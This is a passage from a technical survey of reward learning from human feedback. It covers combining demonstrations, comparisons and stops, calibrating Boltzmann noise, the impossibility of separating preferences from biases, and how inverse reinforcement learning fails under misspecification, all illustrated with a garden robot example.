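|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

If the robot considered her hasty with the button and gave stop presses a beta of 0.2, the weight on 0.5 would fall only to 0.09. In both cases, g = 2 and g = 3 remain hard to tell apart because either value makes her likely to choose the path and to press stop. A second signal helps most when it distinguishes between goals that fit the first signal about equally well.

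Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They start with 1,371 possible weightings of the three. A designer writes a reward function that works in two training environments, but many weightings fit that behaviour, and some of them bring the arm too close to the person or the table elsewhere. The designer then improves one trajectory and compares two others. Every weighting consistent with all three signals produces the best trajectory in both training environments and in two new ones. The researchers chose the signals to suit a known goal and assumed no errors, so the example shows what combining feedback can achieve under ideal conditions.

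Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent once the reward is known, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. The exact rule for two signals is

P(choice and press | g) = P(choice | g) × P(press | g, choice)

and the product rule drops "choice" from the last factor. Suppose the owner's g is really 0.5, but she wrongly believes that the gardener has just reseeded the lawn. Because of this belief she chooses the path, and because of it she later presses stop. If the belief was behind her choice, the press was almost certain to follow whatever her g, so it adds no information and the weight on 0.5 should stay at 0.13. The product rule lowers it to 0.07. After four more presses it would be about 0.005, and the robot would be nearly certain of something false on the strength of one mistaken belief.

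Using several kinds of feedback doesn't solve this problem, because a demonstration, a push and an instruction would all reflect the same belief about the lawn. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### When the person chooses how to respond

Independence can also fail without any mistake. If the owner can either push the robot or press stop, choosing one means deciding against the other. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice and model it with the same formula, with the kinds of feedback as the options. The value of each kind is the average reward of the behaviour it would lead to, and a separate beta describes how well the person chooses between them.

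In the garden, suppose a push always puts the robot on the path, which is worth −6. If the undelivered tools are a loss of 4 to the owner, halting is worth −5, so she would rather press stop. If they are a loss of 10, halting is worth −11, so she would rather push. With a beta of 1, the probability that she presses stop rather than pushing is 0.73 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. Pressing stop is therefore strong evidence that the delivery wasn't urgent. A robot that compares pressing stop only with doing nothing would miss most of this evidence.

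Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a robot has to reach a goal without entering lava, and a simulated person can correct it or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was better. A robot that considered which type of feedback the person chose, as well as the feedback itself, became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was better, and this robot learned that reaching the goal mattered because the person chose not to switch it off. In both layouts, it had lower regret in new environments than a robot that considered only the feedback itself. The advantage was larger when the person was better at choosing between the two types of feedback.

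The researchers then gave the robot wrong values for that skill and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. If the person chose sensibly to some degree, the exact value made little difference to what the robot believed. If she chose between the two kinds of feedback at random, a robot that treated her choice as informative had high regret. A real person may press stop because the button is nearer, so the researchers suggest dropping the meta-choice when people seem to choose their kind of feedback poorly.

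### Fitting beta for each kind of feedback

Most earlier work set beta to 1 or some other fixed number for all feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it is worth measuring. They give the person a known reward function, ask for feedback as though it were her own, and choose the beta that makes this feedback most probable. For comparisons between two options whose values differ by D, where she picks the better one in a share p of cases, the result is

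beta = log(p / (1 − p)) / D

The robot can ask the owner to pretend that g is 2, which would make the path better by 2. If she then picks the path 73% of the time, her beta for comparisons is about 0.5. Her beta for demonstrations, measured the same way, might be different.

In grid-world simulations, Ghosal and colleagues fitted beta using 5 pieces of feedback for each of 4 known reward functions, then used 5 more pieces to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 candidates. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted beta led to much lower regret than a beta of 1 and did about as well as the true beta. They also report that fitting helped when errors were systematic, both in simulations and in a study with human participants.

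They also found that overestimating beta does more harm than underestimating it. Too low a beta only makes the robot learn more slowly, but too high a beta makes it treat mistakes as deliberate. For example, if the owner's g is 0.5 and she picks the path by accident, the true value has a likelihood of 0.27 with a beta of 1, but only 0.007 with a beta of 5.

Ghosal and colleagues support the second half of this argument with a proof that, if the person never makes mistakes, no reward fits their choices better than the true one, whatever beta is assumed. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the garden is a counterexample. An owner with a g of 2 who never makes mistakes picks the path, but with a beta of 1 this choice has a probability of 0.88 under g = 2 and 0.98 under g = 3, so the wrong value fits better. The advice to err on the low side therefore rests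 on the simulations and on the danger of overconfidence.

Calibration also assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose calibration for simplicity and that a learner could instead estimate beta and the reward together.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons?

Several systems start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found support for this order in simulations on eight grids of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. They gave the learner 10 pieces of feedback in each run and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations ruled out many candidate reward functions at first and then added little, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually ruled out more. A learner that could ask for either had lower regret than one with demonstrations alone,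 and reached that level in fewer steps than one with comparisons alone.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why the advantage shifts. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes mistakes. Each piece of feedback then becomes one or more inequalities that the weights must satisfy. A comparison gives only one inequality, while a demonstration gives many, because the action it shows in each state must be at least as good as every alternative.

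In a small example grid, the learner received between 1 and 20 signals of one kind, with results averaged over 100 random samples. Demonstrations left the fewest candidate weights at every number of signals, and comparisons came close only at 15 to 20. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations show that the best route beats the others but don't directly rank two inferior routes, whereas comparisons can rank any pair. Stops compare a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself.

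Both results assume feedback without errors. Ghosal and colleagues found that when beta is low, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even with the same beta for both. A likely reason is that a careless demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of mediocre trajectories, while someone carelessly comparing two trajectories can only err by picking the worse one. Starting with demonstrations is therefore good advice for skilled demonstrators but not for people who struggle to control the robot.

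Different kinds of feedback can also reveal different parts of what a person wants. *MAVRL* (2026) shows this in a grid world. Demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's routes but left large areas unknown. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led to high reward estimates for places the agent often passed through. Ratings identified the goal location but not its surroundings, and stops identified dangerous areas but gave little guidance beyond avoiding them. A model that learned from all four closely recovered the true reward.

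Closing some gaps requires feedback from a new environment, as in the case of the garden with no pond. Larian and colleagues prove that adding more kinds of feedback from the old environment can't close these gaps. Their teaching method therefore picks environments before signals. It repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new inequalities, then chooses signals within the selected environments in the same way.

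They tested this in two simulated domains, a plain grid and a grid with lava. Each domain had 50 layouts, of which they held back 10 for testing, and they repeated the experiment 10 times. On the test layouts, regret was zero in the plain grid and close to zero in the lava grid. A teacher that spread the same number of signals at random did worse in both. In the lava grid, the method needed an average of 5.5 layouts when it taught with demonstrations, 6.9 with corrections, 7.5 with comparisons and 12.0 with stops.

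Stops, however, worked better than comparisons in the lava grid when teaching was random. Lava was the most important feature of the goal, and stops tended to come just before the robot entered it, while two random trajectories rarely differed in their contact with it. How informative feedback is therefore depends on which examples the person responds to, as well as on the form of the response. The teacher in this study knew the true reward and every training layout, so the results describe how well an ideal teacher could do.

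### Combining trained reward models

Researchers who use neural networks often train a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and average the scores, which is simpler than multiplying likelihoods. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description assigns a score to a group of similar situations. For each environment they generated five datasets of 10,000 examples of each kind.

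The two kinds based on descriptions generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Other kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many environments. Descriptions were also least affected when the researchers added noise. But a program computed each description's score by averaging the true rewards in the group, so the learner received almost direct information about the reward function. People would find such scores hard to give, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting them is a challenge. The demonstrations and corrections came from imperfect trained policies, which put these kinds at a disadvantage.

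Averaging all six reward models gave mixed results. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the average matched the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to models that were uncertain about their scores didn't reliably help. In earlier trials on HalfCheetah, every pair that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in those trials, and combinations that included them tended to do worse.

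When likelihoods are multiplied, a signal that fits all candidate goals equally well has no effect on the result. In a plain average, a reward model that learned little still contributes a sixth of the score, and its errors count as much as what each of the other models learned correctly. The poor result in Walker2d is therefore evidence against averaging, but it doesn't test the product rule.

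## Can a learner separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

Most of the methods so far assume that people choose well apart from random errors. Suppose instead that the robot doesn't know how good the owner is at getting what she wants. She takes the path to the house every day. She may mind the grass (g = 2) and know the garden well, or she may not mind it (g = 0) and wrongly believe that the path takes only 3 steps. Her walks look the same in both cases, but the robot should take the path in the first and cross the lawn in the second, saving 2 steps on every trip.

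Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation is enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, even if the learner generally prefers simple explanations.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function represents what she wants. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, false beliefs and biases:

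policy = planner(reward)

The learner sees only the person's policy. The setup makes its task as easy as possible by letting it know the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in states she never reaches. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if they produce it together.

Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be paired with a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it receives. For example, a reward for trampling as much grass as possible fits the owner's walks perfectly if her planner always takes the path, whatever the reward.

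When the teacher model is known, watching the person in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity. This may not help when the model is unknown, because a planner can also specify what the person does in each new environment.

The robot also can't guarantee low regret by choosing a cautious policy. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that for any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply that result here. To see why it holds, take the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and call that gap M. If the robot's policy falls x short of the best under R, its regret is x. Under −R the worst policy becomes the best, so the same robot's regret is M − x. At least one of these two numbers is M / 2 or more, and both R and −R fit everything the robot has seen.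 The result limits what the robot can guarantee, but it doesn't show how likely high regret is.

### Three useless explanations

Preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when many fit, does not rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs, which they call "degenerate", that are simple but useless.

| Planner | Reward | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
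|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything, since all actions are equally good |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each state, 0 for other actions | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does in each state, 0 for other actions | Avoid everything she does |

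The method in the last row works for any pair. An owner who is good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like an owner who wants the opposite and is equally good at acting against her own wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it cannot be much more complex than the policy.

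Suppose the shortest program for the owner's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and each of these conversions adds at most 100 bits. Every compatible pair is then at least 999,900 bits long, and the degenerate ones are at most 1,000,100. Negating both parts of a pair also takes only a short instruction, so a pair containing the owner's true reward is nearly the same length as the one containing its exact opposite.

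### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair. It doesn't show that they are simpler than the reasonable pair, by which Armstrong and Mindermann mean the one that matches human judgements about what is rational. This matters because a simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a reasonable pair 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one would have about a million times its weight. To conclude that the learner would settle on a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be more complex. They conjecture that it is and give three arguments.

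One argument is that human biases are intricate. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must get all such details right. But the policy already includes what people pay after seeing each number, so the only information the pair adds is which price reflects what the goods are worth to them.

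Judgements of what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and between people, and one person may change her mind after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore has to specify whose standard it uses, and the policy doesn't contain that extra information. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that separates wants from mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call indicative but not a proof.

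Whether the conjecture holds depends largely on how the brain produces behaviour. If the brain computes actions from something like a stored reward, the shortest program for the policy might do so too, and extracting the planner and reward from it would take few extra bits. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and the conjecture would be false. If behaviour comes from habits and competing drives that nobody could call a single reward, someone has to add the division into wants and mistakes as an interpretation.

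The same construction works on physics. A theory made of laws and initial conditions has a degenerate alternative, which consists of a single law that allows any event and a compressed list of the events that happen. Physicists can tolerate this because theories that predict the same events are equally useful to them. But a robot that learns a goal keeps the reward and discards the planner, so two planner-reward pairs that make identical predictions can lead it to do opposite things.

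### Would another measure of simplicity help?

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. They restrict their result to languages that can express the basic conversions briefly, and acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But this possibility gives a learner little help, since nobody could design such a language without already knowing the reasonable pair.

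They also consider other measures:

- Counting running time as well as length leaves the indifferent planner unaffected, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pairs are slower, since the planner checks every action, but a planner that can read the reward's code can avoid the extra work.
- Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part.
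- Requiring the two parts to be equally complex excludes all three pairs but allows mixtures, such as an indifferent planner in half the states and a greedy one in the rest.

A more promising alternative is to drop joint simplicity and score each candidate reward by how well the owner's behaviour serves it compared with other policies. Suppose the learner draws policies at random, with simpler ones more likely, and only one in 2^80 serves a certain reward at least as well as the owner's policy does. That reward gets 80 points, minus its own length in bits. The zero reward and the negated reward get no points, because every policy serves them at least as well as the owner's does. Only the owner's policy perfectly serves the reward for doing whatever she does, but describing that reward takes about as many bits as describing her policy, which cancels the points.

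This measure excludes all three degenerate pairs, but only by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. It also can't separate a lasting weakness from a preference. Someone who smokes every day but wishes she could stop is very good at getting cigarettes, so the measure would count smoking as something she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. One candidate is that the way a person reaches a decision matters. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want to win and call because of her cards, or want Bob to win and call because his confident manner makes her think he will. The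 two motives lead to the same call through different steps. A learner could use this difference only if it knew which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, and finding that out is itself a hard problem.

### Inferring preferences and known biases together

Another normative assumption is that mistakes come from a short list of known biases. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use this assumption to infer preferences and biases together. They describe a person by her utilities (the rewards of outcomes), her beliefs, the noise in her choices, how steeply she discounts the future, and whether she foresees her own temptations. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is, given her choices.

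The main bias in their model is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + k × delay. With k = 1 and delays in days, 110 dollars tomorrow counts as 55, so a person offered that or 100 dollars today takes the 100. But 100 dollars in 30 days counts as 3.23 and 110 dollars in 31 days as 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on day 30 and takes the 100 dollars.

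Evans and colleagues apply this to a person looking for somewhere to eat. Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −4 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. The doughnut shop is 10 steps away. The café is 13 steps away, and the shortest route to it passes the doughnut shop. With k = 1, the values are as follows.

| Where she decides | Doughnut | Café |
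|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8/11 − 4/12 = 0.39 | 2/14 + 6/15 = 0.54 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 8 − 4/2 = 6 | 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.7 |

She sets out for the café but ends up with a doughnut. Without discounting, the café is worth 8 and the doughnut 4. Evans and colleagues call a person Naive if she doesn't foresee this change of mind. A Sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

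The route a person takes is evidence about her bias as well as her preference. In their version, another branch of the doughnut shop is slightly nearer, so someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there. The model infers that a person who stops at the further branch is either Naive or very erratic. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist a doughnut on the way. If a noodle shop is closed and she may not know it, she may also have taken the longer route to eat there.

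On three walks, the person bought doughnuts twice and reached the café once. The model that allowed for time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, while a model without it inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 figure is only slightly better than even and depends partly on the prior, since it rises if the prior gives less weight to erratic behaviour.

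Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two routes. Those who saw the Naive route gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation, and those who saw the Sophisticated route favored explanations in which the walker avoided it. The ratings show that the model is built on some of the assumptions people use, but not that the explanations are true, since the walkers were invented.

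*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies joint inference to language models that play games over several rounds. It estimates a model's preferences together with its lapses, its tendency to repeat earlier choices and its tendency to plan only one step ahead. A model that keeps making the same choice may favour the outcome or may just be repeating itself, and joint estimation allows for both explanations.

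### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

If the learner knows a person's bias, it may learn more from her than from someone who makes no mistakes. Random errors can reveal how strongly people feel, as they did in the noisy comparisons. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that systematic errors can also be informative.

Suppose reaching the house is worth 10 to the owner, a bench near the shed is worth either 0 or 1, and she has time for only one of them. If she plans well, she goes to the house in both cases, and the robot learns nothing about the bench's value. If she looks only three steps ahead, she doesn't consider the house because it is too far away, so she stops at the bench if it is worth 1 and walks on if it is worth 0. A robot that knows how far ahead she looks can work out the bench's value from one trip, but one that thinks she plans well would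 conclude from a stop at the bench that she prefers it to the house.

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by altering one part of the standard planning calculation at a time. They made good outcomes seem more likely (optimism), made random events seem more or less predictable (illusion of control), or shortened the time over which the person planned. They tested 20 random environments with 64 candidate rewards each. For every bias except one that distorted the size of gains and losses, there was some strength at which a learner that knew the bias inferred the reward better than it did from a rational person. They chose the best strength for each bias from the same results they then compared, and many other strengths made inference worse, so this doesn't show that a typical human bias would help.

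The mechanism is clearer in a driving simulation, where a car has to merge into a lane and the learner must work out which of four weights the driver gives to speed. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead behaved almost the same with all four weights, so the learner gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.386 units of information. Drivers who planned only 3 steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the learner gained 0.696 units, about half the maximum.

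These gains require an accurate model of the bias. Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the wrong model could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so that the learner can combine evidence from many of them. This isn't enough, because someone who always minimises −R still looks like someone who always maximises R. They therefore also assume either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

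The learner uses a neural network whose structure imitates planning. If some rewards are known, it trains the network to predict the person's policies from them. It then holds the network fixed and adjusts an unknown reward until the network's output matches what the person did. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

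Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random grids of 14 by 14 cells with 8,000 demonstrated policies. The demonstrators were six programs: an optimal planner, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, one that overestimated how likely its moves were to succeed, and one that underestimated this. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent obtained by planning with the inferred reward, averaged separately over the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

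| Learner | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |

Overall, both learning methods did better than either fixed assumption. But when the demonstrators made no random errors, learning their biases was no better than ignoring them. The exact planner, which also ignored the biases, did about 9 points better than any network, because the networks plan only approximately. Learning showed the clearest gain with hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. For them, the network trained on known rewards recovered about 99% of the reward, while the network that assumed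 Boltzmann errors recovered about 76%.

When Shah and colleagues trained the network and rewards together without a near-optimal starting point, the learner obtained only 2.6% of the maximum reward. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, because the learner could still match the demonstrators' actions without having learned a useful reward.

### Learning the reward directly

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does not model the planner, so it needs no approximate one. It trains a network to predict the reward from behaviour, using tasks whose rewards are known. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, this came close to the maximum and, for every demonstrator, matched or beat the earlier network trained on known rewards.

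A learner can infer what people want even from behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target, without picking anything up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true reward. Standard methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

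Consistent errors did less harm than random ones. If the arm always reaches towards the mirror image of the target, the network can learn to reverse the error, but random errors destroy information about where the target is. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method approaches the average of the correct posterior if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

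The method needs many known rewards. On the object-moving task, with demonstrations that circled a wrong location, robots closed 78% of the distance when the network had trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. They closed 2% when it had trained on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. When the labels missed regions that a robot later explored, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit.

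A simulator can supply the true reward for each task, but people's true rewards are much harder to obtain. Chan and colleagues ask how experimenters would know what their subjects really wanted. If the experimenters misjudged the subjects' biases, they would record the wrong rewards as the true ones in the training data.

In games, the reward is fairly clear. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in economics, where researchers can't identify preferences, beliefs and discounting together from behaviour alone. It gives the example of a tennis player serving. If researchers assume that winning the game is worth 1 to her and losing it 0, and restrict the form her beliefs can take, they can infer what she believes about her chances. But her mistakes at tennis may not resemble her mistakes with money. Shah and colleagues think people probably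 have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Teachers who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. A new owner might try every route through the garden before settling on one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can infer from someone who is still practicing.

They first assume only that her average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The robot can then copy her last choice. If its situation never changes, its total loss exceeds hers by at most the loss on one decision, so it soon acts well too. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the alternatives, because once she has settled on the path, she behaves the same way whether she minds the grass a little or a lot.

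The robot can learn more if her choices follow the Boltzmann model and her estimates of the rewards approach the truth. It can then work out each action's value, up to a constant, from how often she picks it. Both results depend on her mistakes fading. If she never tries the lawn and keeps believing that the path is shorter, neither assumption holds.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people who learn in biased ways. A person with confirmation bias, for example, learns more from feedback that supports her view than from feedback that contradicts it. The method manipulates the feedback she receives so that her reaction reveals the bias. This provides more information about her behaviour, but even complete information about behaviour was not enough for Armstrong and Mindermann's learner. The method still needs an assumption about how people learn to infer her preferences from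 her reactions.

### What each method assumes

Each method avoids the impossibility result by adding an assumption that doesn't come from the observed behaviour. For each assumption, the table gives an example of a person the learner would misread by relying on it.

| Method | Assumption from outside the data | Someone it would misread |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Errors are random, and costly ones are rarer | An owner who always thinks the path is shorter than it is |
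| Joint inference (Evans and colleagues) | Biases come from a given list | A student who misses a deadline because she always underestimates how long writing takes |
| Learned planner with known rewards (Shah and colleagues) | Some rewards are known, and planning is the same across tasks | An owner who is careful on assigned errands and careless on her own |
| Learned planner without known rewards (Shah and colleagues) | The person is close to optimal, and planning is the same across tasks | A smoker who has failed to quit for years |
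| Direct prediction (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Some rewards are known, and new behaviour resembles the training behaviour | A visitor who points at things to be avoided, when everyone in the training data pointed at things they wanted |
| Learning from a learner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Mistakes fade with experience | An owner who never tries the lawn |

Experiments can test parts of these assumptions, such as whether people reverse their choices as delays shorten, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. But they can't show which of the two choices to count as the mistake. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as the person's preference, so the café is what she wants and the doughnut is a lapse. A learner that treated her wishes at the shop door as her preference would predict the same walks but would bring her a doughnut.

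## What happens when the learner's model of the teacher is wrong?

No teacher model describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human behaviour differs detectably from the behaviour the standard models generate. The practical question is how much error a learner can tolerate. Some errors leave the learned goal good enough to act on, while others lead the learner to the wrong goal and increase its confidence in that goal with every answer.

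### Misjudged noise and overlooked bias

Suppose the owner compares the path and the lawn so many times that the robot knows exactly how often she picks each. The path is worth −6 and the lawn −4 − 2g, so the path is better by 2g − 2. The robot assumes a Boltzmann teacher with a beta of 1 and solves for g.

If the owner's g is 3, the path is better by 4. But she is more careless than the robot assumes, with a beta of 0.5 instead of 1, so she picks the path only 88% of the time. With a beta of 1, she would pick it that often if the difference were 2, so the robot infers a g of 2. It still ranks the path first, because a wrong beta changes the size of the inferred difference but not which route scores higher.

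The size of g matters once the building work lengthens the path to 9 steps, because the path is then better if g is 3 but the lawn is better if g is 2. The robot wrongly crosses the lawn, but only because it assumes that the penalty for a step is exactly 1. If it also had to infer that penalty, it could explain all her answers with penalties half the true ones, 0.5 per step and 1.5 per cell of grass. The long path would then be worth −4.5 and the lawn −5, so the robot would correctly choose the path.

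Bias does more damage. Suppose the owner's g is 0.5 and her beta really is 1, but she overlooks two of the path's six steps. She thinks the path is worth −4 and the lawn −5, so she picks the path 73% of the time. The robot knows the path has six steps, so it infers from her answers that g is 1.5. It then takes the path, which is worth −6 to her, even though the lawn is worth −5.

More answers to the same question make the robot more confident in its wrong estimate of g. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 1.7 after 100 answers and from 1.48 to 1.52 after 10,000, and the true value is far outside both.

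### Comparisons that expose the misfit

A different question can show the robot that its model is wrong. Suppose another route runs along the fence and, like the path, takes six steps and crosses no grass. The robot expects the owner to pick the path half the time, but she picks it 88% of the time because she thinks the path is two steps shorter. No value of g or beta can explain this, since the routes are equally long and neither has grass.

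She could also compare the lawn with a route along its edge, which has 5 steps and one cell of grass. She sees both routes correctly and picks the lawn 62% of the time, which implies a g of 0.5. The robot now has two estimates, 0.5 and 1.5, that can't both be right.

The robot will notice the conflict only if it checks its predictions against her answers. If it pools equal numbers of answers to the two questions, the best single fit is a g of about 1.28. With that value, it predicts that she picks the path over the lawn 64% of the time and the lawn over the edge 43% of the time. The actual rates are 73% and 62%. The robot would still take the path. Checking would tell it only that something is wrong, not which of the two answers to trust.

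Some biases pass every such check. If the owner wrongly believes the gardener has just reseeded the lawn, she avoids grass in every comparison, exactly as an owner with a high g would. More comparisons of routes therefore can't distinguish her mistake from a preference.

### Which teacher models tolerate errors

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general theory. They treat a teacher model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. One such function describes how the teacher really behaves, and the learner assumes another. With unlimited data, the learner infers a reward function for which the assumed model predicts the teacher's observed policy. The assumed model is robust to the error if every reward function the learner could infer this way is equivalent to the true one.

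The learned reward can be equivalent to the true reward by two standards. The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table lists the errors that each model tolerates. In the entropy model, a person earns a bonus for varying her actions.

| Assumed teacher | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
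|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong beta only |
| Entropy bonus | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

A learner that uses the optimality model fails because it assumes every action it sees is a best action, so it counts an inferior action among the best even if the teacher takes it only occasionally. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model allows for inferior actions and considers how often the teacher takes each action, so it still identifies the best actions as long as the teacher takes them most often. This condition holds for the careless owner but not for the owner who overlooks two steps, because she usually picks the worse route.

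Both standards apply only to the environment where the learner observed the teacher. The theorem about beta also assumes the learner can rescale every reward, so its guarantee doesn't cover a robot that holds the penalty for each step fixed and then faces a longer path.

### Small errors about patience and surroundings

The table assumes that the learner knows the teacher's discount factor and the environment she is planning for. If the learner is wrong about either, none of the three models guarantees that it will correctly identify even the best policies. In 2023 Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor and environment would give nearly correct results, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is not guaranteed.

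The STARC distance measures how far the learned reward function is from the true one. It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of about 0.5 means the rankings are roughly unrelated. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same limit holds for any error about the environment's outcome probabilities.

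The gate on the path shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot assumes a gamma of 0.9, but the owner's is 0.89. The robot can add 900 to the reward for entering the gate and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At a gamma of 0.9 the two cancel, so its predictions of her behaviour stay the same and no observation will rule the change out. At her own gamma, the penalty for leaving is worth only 890 on entry, so passing through the gate seems to be worth 10, which is more than the total penalty for the trip. If her gamma were 0.899, rewards ten times as large would have the same effect.

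Errors about the environment do the same through redistribution, as rain did on the slope. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent on a grid acts as though the ground were slippery and a move to the right were equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function could give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another could give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on slippery ground, but on firm ground, where every move goes straight, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1. The owner who overlooks two steps makes this kind of error, because she plans for a shorter path than the garden really has.

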